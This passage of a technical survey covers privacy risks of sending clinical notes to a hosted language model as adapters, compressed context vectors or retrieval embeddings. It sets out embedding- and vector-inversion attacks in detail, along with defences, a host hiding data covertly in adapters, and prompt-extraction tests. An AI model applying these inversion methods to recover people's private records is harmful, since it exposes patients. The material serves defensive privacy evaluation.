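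The objection has limits, because the clinic would read each note only once, perhaps overnight on a slow machine, while the host answered questions from hundreds of staff all day. The clinic may not need to run the whole model either. When Zhong and colleagues gave CLIK only the hidden states of a middle layer, it scored 45.2 on SQuAD, compared with 46.3 with all the layers. The clinic could presumably run just the first half of the model, though half of 284 billion parameters is still far more than most clinics could manage.

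A separate, smaller reader is the more promising design, and of the six only DistilledPRAG uses one. Charakorn and colleagues showed that Doc-to-LoRA can also work with a different model as its reader, though its SQuAD score relative to a model reading the passage fell from 0.81 to 0.71. But that reader was larger than the target, with 4 billion parameters to the target's 2 billion, so the experiment doesn't show that a small reader can serve a large target. No one has tested how well a network that fits on a clinic's own server could write adapters for a model the size of DeepSeek v4 Flash.

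The host also has to cooperate by loading weights that a customer supplies and switching them between requests. In *FedMosaic*, the server that runs the model is designed to do this, and Zhong and colleagues ran 32 requests with 32 different adapters in one batch, so the technical obstacle is small. A commercial host may still refuse, because an adapter can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge, and the host can't easily tell whether a customer's adapter contains a patient's note or an update that removes the model's safety training.

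Training the generator also requires access to the target model's weights, because the training signal passes through the model. If the host keeps its weights secret, only the host can train the generator. It could do so on public documents and give customers a copy to run themselves. DistilledPRAG's training used only Wikipedia, so the clinic would not have to hand over any notes. But the clinic would depend on a network built by the party it wants to hide its notes from. A dishonest host could train the generator to write each note into the adapter in a form that only the host can decode, much as RAGLeak hides retrieved text in a model's answers. The clinic would have no obvious way to notice, because the adapters would look ordinary and the answers would be correct.

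## Passing documents to the model as vectors

A host that refuses to load customers' weights might still accept an unusual input. Instead of sending an adapter, the clinic could replace the words of Joan Pettifer's note with a few context vectors, a method that researchers call soft compression. (Hard compression deletes words or summarises the text, so the host can still read whatever remains.)

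### Retrieval vectors and context vectors

The search uses the note's retrieval vector only to score the note, and the language model never processes it. A context vector skips the embedding lookup and goes directly into the model's input, among the embeddings of the nurse's question, as if it were one more word.

Each vector passed to the model needs as many numbers as the model's own embeddings, in a form that the model's layers can use. *OSCAR* (Louis, Formal and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers have to train a compressor for the specific model that will read its output. As with adapters, the clinic would have to start again if the host switched models.

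Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, define the goal formally. A compressor f takes a text T of L tokens and a compression rate r, and returns L/r vectors, rounded up. For any prompt q, the model should respond to the vectors as it would to the text:

P(y | T, q) ≈ P(y | f(T, r), q)

"Any prompt" includes a request to repeat the text. A compressor that met this goal perfectly would hide nothing from whoever runs the model.

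### How 128 tokens become 8 vectors

Most compressors are language models. To compress a 128-token passage at a rate of 16, the system adds 128/16 = 8 memory tokens to the end of the passage. These tokens stand for no word and have embeddings learned in training. The compressor processes all 136 tokens, and attention lets each memory token gather information from the passage. The system keeps the final hidden states of the eight memory tokens and discards the other 128. The answering model then reads those eight vectors and the question. With five passages, it reads 40 vectors instead of 640 passage tokens.

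Feldman and Artzi also tried mean pooling, a simpler method that needs no memory tokens. The compressor computes a hidden state for every token and averages each run of 16 neighbouring states. With runs of 2, for example, the states [1 0], [3 2], [0 4] and [2 2] would become [2 1] and [1 3]. They let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so even the first average can include information from the end of the passage.

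"Compression" here means fewer input positions. In a model such as Mistral-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the eight vectors contain 32,768, whereas the passage needs only 128 token IDs. The vectors are easily large enough to hold the whole passage, and *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) showed that even one vector can hold a much longer text.

### Training the compressor to restore the text

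Training determines what the vectors contain. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, trained a compressor on the most direct objective, getting the original text back. Their system, ICAE, turns up to 512 tokens into 128 vectors. The compressor is a Llama model with a LoRA adapter, and the same Llama model without the adapter reads the vectors. Training has three parts:

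1. The unmodified model learns nothing, but the compressor learns to produce vectors m1 to mk from which that model can restore the text c. The loss is −log P(c | m1, ..., mk; θ), with a special token to signal that the task is restoration.
2. The compressor also learns to produce vectors from which the model can continue the text. Ge and colleagues added this because they expected restoration alone to generalise poorly.
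3. The compressor then trains on 240,000 examples, each with a text, a prompt about it and a good response.

Training changes only the LoRA adapter and the memory token embeddings, which add about 1% to the model's parameters. A document owner would still need the whole Llama model to run the compressor.

Like the Internalizer's objective, the restoration objective is bad for privacy because it rewards vectors from which the host's model can reproduce the document. ICAE restored texts of up to about 300 tokens almost perfectly, which Ge and colleagues counted as a success.

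Training vectors to restore a document's text can also make the model less likely to follow instructions. In *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen model vectors trained this way, then told it to ignore the document and output a particular string of random letters. The model reproduced the document instead, though it followed the instruction when given the document as text. They found that restoration training draws the model's attention to the vectors and away from the rest of the input. In the clinic, such a model might answer the nurse's question about a diagnosis by reciting the whole note, including the phone number.

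### Reusing the retrieval vector

The clinic has already computed a retrieval vector for every note, and *xRAG* (2024) proposes giving that vector to the language model. A two-layer network called a projector converts the vector into the form of the model's embeddings. Training adjusts only the projector, not the search encoder or the language model. The projector adds 0.46% to the parameters of Mistral-7B. In the experiments, xRAG replaced Wikipedia passages averaging about 180 tokens with one context vector each.

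The projector first learns from a paraphrasing exercise. The model sees the projected vector W(E), followed by a statement that the text above could be paraphrased in a certain way, and has to produce the original passage. The loss is the usual next-token loss:

− Σi log P(di | W(E), instruction, d1, ..., di−1)

The target is the passage itself, despite the word "paraphrased". The projector then trains on about a million examples of question answering, reading comprehension and summarisation, with two losses. One rewards the correct answer, and the other is the KL divergence between the model's predictions given the passage and its predictions given the vector.

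xRAG requires the least from the document owner of all these designs. The clinic would run the projector and the search encoder, which it needs anyway if it keeps its index in-house. But the paper justifies the design by observing that a retrieval vector "reveals (almost) as much information as the text", which is an argument against its privacy. If the clinic also rented a search index, the index operator would hold the same vector before projection, so two companies would each have a vector they could try to invert.

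### Learning from a model that reads the text

Louis, Déjean and Clinchant (2025) found in *PISCO* that training compressors to restore text was mostly unnecessary. They tried several versions of this training and compared how well each compressor restored text with how accurately it later answered questions. The correlation was only 0.20. Some compressors restored text almost perfectly, with a ROUGE-L above 0.99, but answered questions no better than the rest.

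PISCO instead uses distillation, like DistilledPRAG and Doc-to-LoRA. A teacher model reads the question and five retrieved passages as text and writes an answer a. The student reads the same question and the compressed passages c1 to c5, and learns to write the same answer:

− Σi log P(ai | q, c1, ..., c5, a1, ..., ai−1)

Louis and colleagues trained PISCO on 453,000 questions about Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. At a compression rate of 16, it uses the memory-token method to turn each passage into eight vectors. One copy of the language model acts as the compressor and another as the reader, each with its own LoRA adapter. Performance fell sharply when the researchers froze the reader, so the host would have to load the reader's adapter. Unlike Parametric RAG's adapters, this one is the same for all documents and contains none of the clinic's notes, so the host could load it once and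 inspect it.

The answer loss doesn't train the student to repeat a passage, but the vectors still retain much of the wording. Louis and colleagues projected the vectors of a sample passage onto the model's vocabulary and found most of the passage's words among the results. Each of the eight vectors was most similar to the tokens in one stretch of the passage. If the clinic's notes all followed a template, the host could work out which vector was likely to contain the diagnosis.

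Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, object that distillation also teaches the student the teacher's mistakes. Their system, DEX-Comp, compresses documents in much the same way, but divides the training questions according to whether the teacher answered them correctly. On questions the teacher got right, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. On the others, it learns by reinforcement: it writes several answers, and each one that contains the correct answer earns a reward of 1. The system then standardises the rewards within each group:

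advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

If one answer out of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answer more likely. A penalty keeps the student from drifting too far from what it learned in the first stage. The reward depends only on the answer, so the student would score lower if the vector lost the fact needed for that answer. This improves accuracy, but it also trains the compressor to keep the details that a host might want.

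DEX-Comp sets the number of vectors by dividing a document's length in tokens by 16 and rounding down. If Joan Pettifer's note has 40 tokens, it becomes two vectors, and the host can tell that the original had between 32 and 47 tokens. PISCO always makes eight vectors, so the host can't tell a document's length from the count.

Both systems compress each document once, before answering any questions. Their compressors are as large as the model that answers them, so the hardware objection to most adapter generators also applies to these systems.

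### Compressing after the question arrives

A compressor that runs before the question is known has to prepare for every question someone might ask. It can't leave out a phone number, for example, because a nurse might need it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) describes this as a loss of capacity, since the compressor must spread its limited space over all possible questions. A compressor that has already seen the question can use all its space for the relevant part of the document.

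OSCAR (Louis, Formal and colleagues) makes this practical with a fast compressor that reads the question together with one retrieved passage and returns eight vectors for a 128-token passage. In one version, a 1-billion-parameter compressor produces vectors for a 24-billion-parameter model, so a document owner could run the compressor on modest hardware.

Sakhno, Davydenko and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMem*, also use a compressor of about 1 billion parameters, with Mistral-7B as the reader. AdaMem gives more vectors to passages that seem more relevant. The compressor reads the question and passage, cut to 128 tokens in total, and produces a relevance score along with the vectors. The system standardises the scores ŝ across the retrieved passages and divides a fixed budget of B vectors among them:

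share of passage i = B × exp(ŝi/τ) / Σj exp(ŝj/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the division favours the best passages. Suppose the clinic retrieves three long notes with scores of 5, 3 and 1, τ is 1 and the budget is 27 vectors. Standardising the scores gives about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the notes receive 19, 6 and 2 vectors after rounding. With many passages, the least relevant can receive no vectors, so the host gets nothing from them.

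Training has three stages. The compressor first learns to restore and continue ordinary text. It then learns to help the reader match a teacher's answers, and finally does the same with 25 retrieved passages per question. In the last two stages, the loss is

L = Lgen + 0.1 Lrank

where Lgen is the next-token loss on the teacher's answer and Lrank is the squared difference between the compressor's relevance scores and those of a separate reranker.

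Question-aware compression could protect privacy better than the other designs. When the nurse asks about the diagnosis, the vectors don't need to include the phone number. But the training doesn't penalise the compressor for including it, and AdaMem's first stage teaches it to preserve whole texts. Sakhno and colleagues tested the answers but didn't test what the vectors leave out. The division of the vector budget also reveals information, because a host that received 19 vectors for one note and two for another would know which patient the question concerned.

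| Design | What the compressor reads | What training rewards | Number of vectors | What the owner would have to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | Passage | Restoring and continuing the text, then responding to prompts | 128 for up to 512 tokens | The target model with an adapter, once per document |
| xRAG | Retrieval vector | Restoring the text, then answering as if the model had read it | 1 per passage | Search encoder and small projector, once per document |
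| PISCO | Passage | Repeating the answers of a model that read the text | 8 per 128-token passage | A model as large as the reader, once per document |
| DEX-Comp | Passage | Imitating correct answers, then finding correct answers where the teacher failed | Length divided by 16 | A model as large as the reader, once per document |
| AdaMem | Question and passage | Restoring and continuing text, then matching a teacher's answers and a reranker's scores | A shared budget, by default about 1 per 16 tokens | A 1-billion-parameter model, for every question |

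### Stored keys and values

The clinic could also process a document in advance and store its key-value cache. According to Louis, Formal and colleagues, the TurboRAG system processes each retrieved document separately, so the host can reuse that document's keys and values. But an uncompressed cache gives the document very little protection. Luo and colleagues recovered prompts almost word for word from one layer's cache.

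Some designs store only the keys and values of the memory tokens. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) explains that a compressor can pass on either the last hidden states of its special tokens or their keys and values from every layer. Keys and values hold more, but *xRAG* cites 1.05 megabytes per token, so eight memory tokens would take about 8 megabytes. Feldman and Artzi consider the storage and network traffic a serious obstacle for RAG.

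A larger representation also gives an attacker more to study. But the attack by Luo and colleagues matched each cache entry to one candidate token, while a memory token's entry mixes information from the whole passage, so their results don't show how much text someone could recover from a compressed cache. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested a different threat, in which a user asks a model to reveal its hidden instructions while the cache is compressed to various degrees. It counts close paraphrase as leakage, which is a sensible standard for medical notes too.

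### Few tests of privacy

ICAE, xRAG, PISCO, DEX-Comp and AdaMem are designed to process long texts more efficiently. None is designed to hide the text from the host, and no published study appears to have tested whether they can do so with private documents. Chen and colleagues do want to keep text from the host, but they compare DistilledPRAG with PISCO only on accuracy.

The privacy research closest to soft compression studies other kinds of vector or other systems. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, multiply every retrieval vector by the same secret random matrix, which shrinks it to 100 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. This changes which passages the search returns, so attack queries find their targets less reliably. On company emails, the number of private details leaked fell from 217 to 3. However,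 the retrieved passages still enter the prompt as text, and the attacker in their threat model sees only the answers. They explicitly exclude anyone who can access the embeddings, including the host and the index operator.

Two other papers consider a customer who runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a host. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), the customer compresses each token's hidden state from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256 before sending it. An attacker who knew the model and the compression method still recovered an average of 19% to 69% of the tokens, depending on the layer and the training run. The test kept one vector per token, so it is weak evidence about a design that merges 16 tokens into each vector.

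*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) comes nearer to a compressor built for privacy. It trains a narrow layer to preserve what the model needs for its task while making the prompt harder to reconstruct. An attacker recovered 85–89% of sensitive tokens at the weakest setting and 54–58% at the strongest. The layer learned to scramble names and codes while leaving ordinary words mostly intact, without anyone labelling which tokens were sensitive. This suits a patient's note, but a clinic could hardly accept a method that lets an attacker recover more than half of the sensitive tokens.

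### What a test would have to show

A person can't interpret a list of 32,768 numbers, but the host runs a model that can answer questions from it. Compressors such as PISCO encode a document before the question is known. With one of these, the host could keep the vectors and replace the nurse's question with a request for Joan Pettifer's phone number, without reconstructing the note.

Colaco and Lahjouji give a lower bound on error that makes the problem more exact. If a compressed representation carries at most B bits of information, the answer is uncertain by H bits, and there are N possible answers, then

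probability of error ≥ (H − B − 1) / log2 N

The last four digits of a random phone number have 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. If the vectors carried only 5 bits about those digits, the model would get them wrong at least (13.3 − 5 − 1) / 13.3 = 55% of the time. Vectors that let the model answer reliably must therefore carry nearly all of the information, in a form that the host's own model can use. The same bound applies to adapters. It doesn't determine how much the vectors retain of the rest of the text, such as names and dates that no one has asked about, which only an attack on actual vectors can measure.

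How much the vectors reveal will depend on whether the attacker has the compressor. If the clinic uses one that anyone can download, the host can run it on millions of public texts and train a network to reverse it. The host can also check guesses by writing two versions of Joan Pettifer's note, one with type 1 diabetes and one with type 2, compressing both and seeing which result matches the vectors it received. It doesn't need to reconstruct the note to do this, but it must already know most of the wording. The clinic could train its own compressor and keep the weights secret, which is feasible for a PISCO-sized model (Louis and colleagues trained theirs in under two days on one GPU). A fair test would cover both a secret compressor and a public one.

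A weak attack can also make a bad defence look good. Liu, Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of RAG protection that a reconstruction score near zero is meaningful only if the same attack works on the unprotected system. ICAE would be a useful control for context vectors, because Ge and colleagues have shown that the text can be recovered from its vectors. If an attack failed on ICAE, its failure on PISCO or AdaMem would not show that they protect the text. The test documents should also contain many arbitrary details that the model can't supply from memory, such as Joan Pettifer's phone number.

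## Recovering text from vectors

The clinic could keep Joan Pettifer's three sentences on its own systems and rent only the part of a search index that stores vectors. The index operator would then hold one list of several hundred numbers for her note. If the clinic also compressed its notes for the language model, the model's host would hold a few context vectors. Researchers have attacked retrieval vectors far more often than context vectors, but much of the attack method applies to both.

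### Guessing a text and checking the guess

An attacker who can run the encoder f can encode public texts, keep the pair (x, f(x)) for each text x, and train a language model to write x when given f(x). A 2023 attack called GEIA works this way. According to *ctELM* (2026), it feeds the vector to GPT-2 in place of the first token, and GPT-2 then writes the sentence. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, repeated the experiments and came within 1% to 2% of the original scores. The sentences were short, averaging 12 words in one dataset and 18 in the other, compared with 27 words in Joan Pettifer's note.

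Morris and colleagues published vec2text in the same year. It adds a way of checking each guess:

1. A model called the inverter turns the target vector e into 16 artificial tokens and writes a first guess, x0, from them.
2. The attacker encodes the guess and compares its vector with the target.
3. A second model, the corrector, reads the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a new guess:

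   x(t+1) = corrector(xt, f(xt), e, e − f(xt))

4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the vectors stop getting closer.

For Joan Pettifer's note, the first guess might be "A patient came in with thirst and was found to have diabetes". Its vector would be close to the target but not identical. The corrector has learned in training which changes of wording move a vector toward the target, so it might add a date or a name. This is possible because the search encoder gives similar texts similar vectors, which also makes the index useful to the clinic.

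In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

### What an attacker needs

At first, this kind of attack took a lot of data and computation. Vec2text needs about 5 million pairs and two days of training on four GPUs, and the attacker has to start again for every encoder. Later attacks need much less, as the table shows. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares all of them.

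| Attack | Pairs from the target's encoder | Use of that encoder | What the attacker trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | 5 million | To make pairs and check guesses | Two models per encoder |
| GEIA (2023) | About 100,000 | To make pairs | One model per encoder |
| TEIA (2024) | About 8,000, leaked | None | An imitation of the encoder, and a decoder |
| ALGEN (2025) | 1 to 1,000, leaked | None after the leak | One decoder for all encoders |
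| ZSinvert (2025) | None | To check guesses | One correction model for all encoders |
| Zero2Text (2026) | None | To check guesses | Nothing in advance |

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, train a decoder on public text for an encoder of their own. To use it on someone else's vectors, they look for a matrix W that converts one encoder's vectors into the other's. With b leaked texts, whose vectors are eV in the victim's encoder and eA in the attacker's, W minimises

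Σi ‖eA,i − eV,i W‖²

A standard formula gives W, the matrix that converts the clinic's vectors into the attacker's, in one step. Suppose two leaked texts have the vectors [1 0] and [0 1] in the clinic's encoder and [0 2] and [1 0] in the attacker's. Then W = [0 2; 1 0], and multiplying a stolen vector [3 1] by W gives [1 6], which the attacker's decoder can turn into text.

With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of 0.38 to 0.46 on six encoders, including two from OpenAI. Vec2text, trained on the same pairs, stayed below 0.20. Chen, Xu and Bjerva call an attack with a single leaked pair partly successful, but it scored only about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for random vectors. With about 30 pairs, ALGEN passed 0.20. Even with 1,000 pairs, it recovered exact details poorly. On one OpenAI encoder, its F1 was 34 out of 100 for the names of organisations, but only 14 for dates and 15 for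 numbers. From Joan Pettifer's vector, ALGEN would therefore be more likely to recover the mention of diabetes than the phone number.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, an attack that needs no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. It prompts an ordinary language model with "tell me a story" and builds the text word by word. At each word, it keeps the 30 openings whose vectors are closest to the target, without using the language model's own scores to rank them. It then prompts the model for a sentence similar to the best result and searches again. Finally, a correction model produces a cleaner version from several rough ones. The correction model took ten minutes to train on one GPU. It was trained only on inversions of one encoder's vectors, but it also improved the results on three other encoders.

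ZSinvert reached a word-overlap F1 of 50 to 60 out of 100 on 32-token web passages, well short of an exact copy, but its paraphrases can keep the facts. From the vector of a passage about removing a 45-foot tree for around $450, it recovered both numbers. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the first 32 tokens of Enron emails and asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 answered yes for 82% to 92% of them, depending on the encoder. The test is lenient, but the encoder with the highest leakage had an F1 of only 22, so word overlap can miss much of what an attacker learns.

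An email took about 30 seconds to invert. At that speed, one GPU would need 69 days to invert 200,000 notes. An attacker interested in one patient could work much faster by encoding "Joan Pettifer, diabetes" with the same encoder, searching the stolen index for the nearest vectors, and inverting only those.

According to Raelijohn and colleagues, Zero2Text, an attack by Kim and colleagues, uses a pretrained language model to write candidate sentences and learns its conversion matrix as it runs by sending those sentences to the target's encoder.

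Every attack in the table needs either the encoder or some leaked pairs, so the clinic might try keeping its choice of encoder secret. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker could identify the encoder by sending a search system odd queries, such as random letters or "Short answer only", and comparing the documents it returns with those that each candidate encoder would return. This requires a copy of the documents, so it works on systems that search public collections but not on the clinic's notes. The index operator can narrow down the encoder more easily by counting the numbers in each vector. GTR-base, a public encoder from Google, produces 768, Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536.

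### Commercial encoders and clinical notes

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on two commercial encoders and on GTR-base. They trained it separately for each encoder on web passages. Training took about 60 hours on five GPUs for OpenAI's encoder. They then tried to recover 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

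| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The 47.4% figure is alarming for a clinic, although the health-related texts were requests that people had typed to a chatbot, picked out by words such as "symptom" and "patient". Many may share stock openings like "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess easily. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how well a model could guess without the vector, so their results don't show how much of the recovered text depended on it. They also didn't count how many names or numbers the attack recovered. However, they allowed only five rounds of correction and trained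 each attack once, so a more determined attacker might do better.

The first sentence of Joan Pettifer's note has 64 characters, which is short enough for the test. The whole note has 159, and many clinics would store much longer chunks.

A result on real clinical notes seems to point the other way. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) ran a ready-made version of vec2text on the vectors of 100 unprotected intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, a hospital dataset. The reconstructions had a ROUGE-L of about 0.009, so almost nothing matched the originals.

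This doesn't mean that clinical notes are safe as vectors, because the inverter had no medical training and the notes were full of doctors' shorthand. The same inverter did much better on medical records in plainer language. It recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames from 1,000 synthetic records, and every patient's age and gender from another synthetic set with a very regular structure. Since surnames are much harder to guess than gender, most of the difference probably comes from how well the attack suited the text. An attacker who wanted hospital notes could train on medical text instead of web passages, and the original vec2text experiments included personal details from clinical notes.

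If the clinic added a defence to its vectors and then measured a ROUGE-L of 0.009, the defence might still have done nothing, because a weak attacker can also produce a low score. Liu and colleagues use the MIMIC-III result as their example of this.

Deleting a note may not remove its vector either. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a popular vector database, through its ordinary interface. The database stopped returning them, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file. The text vec2text reconstructed from deleted Wikipedia records of up to 512 characters had a ROUGE-L of 0.207, and from a separate set of 98 biographies it recovered 25.5% of people's names. If Joan Pettifer asked the clinic to erase her record, her vector could survive in the operator's files and backups. The researchers propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on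 deletion, which works only if no copy of the key remains on disk.

### The host already has a decoder

An attacker who steals retrieval vectors has to find or train a model that can turn them back into text. The host of a system that uses context vectors already runs such a model, because the language model has to produce text from those vectors to answer the nurse.

How easily the host can recover the text depends on how engineers trained the compressor. With ICAE, the host can add the special token for restoring text and let the model write out the note. With xRAG, it can reuse the paraphrasing instruction from the projector's training. PISCO and DEX-Comp have no such command, because their training rewards answering questions instead of restoring text. But a host with a copy of the compressor could train a decoder for it, as GEIA does for an encoder, and then correct the decoder's guesses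 as vec2text does. AdaMem's compressor also reads the question, but that wouldn't stop the host, which receives the nurse's question as plain text.

Context vectors can also hold more detail than retrieval vectors. With a reader like Mistral-7B, PISCO's eight vectors contain about 43 times as many numbers as a retrieval vector from GTR-base. Training could leave much of that capacity unused, so size alone isn't enough to tell how much text a host could recover.

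Few studies directly measure how much text can be recovered from vectors. The most relevant measurement comes from Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku's *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), which had a different purpose. For each of 100 pairs of physics papers, they mixed the two papers' representations in different proportions and asked a language model to write an abstract for the mixture. With ICAE's vectors, 73% of the tokens in the new abstracts also appeared in the source papers, compared with 52% to 55% when the model read the two papers as text.

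Those lower figures show how much overlap to expect from any abstract on the same subject, so the vectors account for roughly 20 extra points of copying. The model copied without being asked to, which fits the earlier finding that restoration training makes a model recite. But Mansuri and colleagues weren't attacking the vectors and didn't measure whether names or numbers came through. For compressors trained without restoration, the closest evidence is the PISCO experiment described earlier, which found most of the words in one sample passage by projecting its vectors onto the vocabulary. Neither result shows how much of a private note a determined host could recover.

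### Adding noise

The simplest defence for a retrieval vector z is to add a small random number to each entry before sending it:

y = z + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise added to each entry of a vector comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Encoders usually scale their vectors to length 1. With 768 entries and σ = 0.01, the noise moves a vector by about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, enough to matter to an attacker who relies on exact differences. Search can tolerate more noise because it only has to rank documents by rough similarity.

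The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues with those of Jin, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration*.

| Noise (σ) | Search | vec2text | GEIA | ZSinvert (F1 out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Works | Works | Works | 50 to 62 |
| 0.01 | Works | Fails | Works | 50 to 60 |
| 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | 30 to 38 |

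Adding noise at a level of 0.01 blocks vec2text and keeps search usable, but GEIA and ZSinvert still work at that level. Enough noise to stop GEIA also ruins the search. ZSinvert looks only for texts whose vectors are close to the target, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it succeeds wherever the vectors are still good enough for retrieval.

Vec2text can recover from added noise too. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces its failure to the correction step. If the encoder adds fresh noise every time, the target vector and the guess's vector each carry their own, so the difference between them contains noise of about √2 × 0.28 = 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector ends up responding mostly to noise.

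Their attack, DAEI, cleans the vectors first. A network computes a correction r(y) to add to each noisy vector. The obvious way to train it would be to compare the result with the clean vector, but the attacker has none. A statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives a substitute that, on average, has the same minimum:

‖r(y)‖² + 2σ² div r(y)

The first term keeps the correction small. The second, the divergence, measures how the correction changes as y moves, and it is negative when the network pulls nearby points together. Training therefore favours a network that moves scattered vectors back towards where the vectors of real texts lie. The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% from ten encodings of the same text.

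DAEI's BLEU score, which measures matching phrases, was about two and a half times vec2text's on the same noisy vectors, and its F1 and ROUGE-L scores were 32% to 60% higher. The clinic's index operator could probably also train a cleaning network on exact pairs of clean and noisy vectors, which the attacker in the test could not do. If the clinic uses a public encoder and adds the noise itself, the operator can make as many clean vectors as it likes for this training.

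The clinic would also have to be careful about uploading the same note repeatedly. If it encoded Joan Pettifer's note nine times, adding fresh noise each time, the operator could average the nine vectors and cut the noise to a third.

### Noise that targets the decoder

Jin and colleagues replace random noise with changes designed to confuse a decoder. Their system, EntroGuard, trains a small network G against a stand-in attacker, a language model that has learned to turn vectors into text. The training minimises

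α Lsimilarity − β Lentropy − γ LCE

Lsimilarity is the cosine distance between the original and altered vectors, so minimising it helps preserve search accuracy. Lentropy measures how uncertain the stand-in attacker's next-word predictions are at each layer, and LCE measures how far its output is from the true text. Both have minus signs, so training makes them as large as the similarity term allows. A final step keeps the total change at about the size of random noise with σ = 0.01.

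Against GEIA, ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, fell from about 0.51 to 0.007 on average, and exact matches fell from 22% to none. Random noise of the same size had little effect. With one encoder, Sentence-T5, it reduced ROUGE-2 on web search questions only from 0.64 to 0.54.

Search quality changed little, as measured by NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank first. On the same web questions, it fell from 0.508 to 0.493 with the Sentence-T5 encoder and from 0.285 to 0.265 with SimCSE-BERT. On some other collections it rose slightly.

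EntroGuard is the most promising of these defences, but Jin and colleagues built it to protect a user's questions from a company that searches public documents. A clinic would want to alter the stored notes instead, which are much longer than questions. In addition, the attacker in these tests had learned from unaltered vectors. An operator that obtained a copy of G could run it on public texts and train a decoder on the altered vectors. DAEI's success against random noise suggests that this attack is worth testing before anyone relies on EntroGuard.

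Chen, Xu and Bjerva tried other defences against ALGEN and concluded that none worked. Shuffling the entries of every vector in the same secret order lowered ROUGE-L on an OpenAI encoder only from 0.38 to 0.34. Shuffling is a linear operation, so the matrix W that ALGEN fits to the leaked pairs can undo it. Random noise with σ = 0.05 cut the score to 0.21, but it also cut the accuracy of a classifier that used the vectors from 74.5% to 49.5%.

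Their conclusion seems too pessimistic about one method, local differential privacy, which adds noise according to a formal privacy budget. With it, the reconstructions scored 0.11 to 0.13, about the same as random vectors (0.12), so the attack apparently recovered nothing. At the loosest privacy setting, the classifiers were almost as accurate as with unprotected vectors. But the classifiers were tested only on sentiment and simple inference, with 200 examples each, and a clinic would need to know whether the nurse's search still found the right note.

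## Recovering text from adapters

As with context vectors, the host of an adapter-based system already runs the model it needs for an attack. It can attach Joan Pettifer's adapter, ask the model any question, and train other networks on the outputs.

### Two tests that favour adapters

Chen and colleagues attacked DistilledPRAG themselves, assuming an attacker who had obtained many documents along with the adapters generated from them. Using 30,000 such pairs, with 100 held back for testing, they trained a decoder based on LongT5 to reconstruct each document from its adapter's weights. ROUGE-2 recall, the share of a document's word pairs that reappear in the reconstruction, never rose above 9%, even after more than ten passes through the training data. Most of the output was repetitive nonsense, and one of the best reconstructions still had the wrong dates, names and titles.

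Chen and colleagues then replaced the decoder with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which wrote fluent text but did no better on the key details. Their description is ambiguous about how Llama used the adapter. They write of "feeding it the LoRA parameters", which suggests that Llama received the parameters as input, as LongT5 had. But they also gave it DistilledPRAG's placeholder token, which has a clear purpose only if the adapter is attached and running. The difference matters because running the adapter would have been a much more serious attack.

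The test also lacked two controls. It didn't include a score for the wrong document's adapter, so we can't tell whether the 9% came from the adapter or from word pairs common to most Wikipedia articles. Like the tests on vectors, it also needed a case where the attack should succeed, such as adapters known to contain their text.

*FedMosaic* reports a different kind of test, in which attackers only sent prompts, on 300 privacy-sensitive samples. The researchers attacked text-based RAG with prompts meant to extract retrieved passages. FedMosaic has no passages in its context, so they used prompts meant to extract training data instead. Targeted attacks, which ask for a particular kind of information, recovered nothing from FedMosaic on any of four measures. Text-based RAG scored 102.20 on one of these, the amount of target information recovered.

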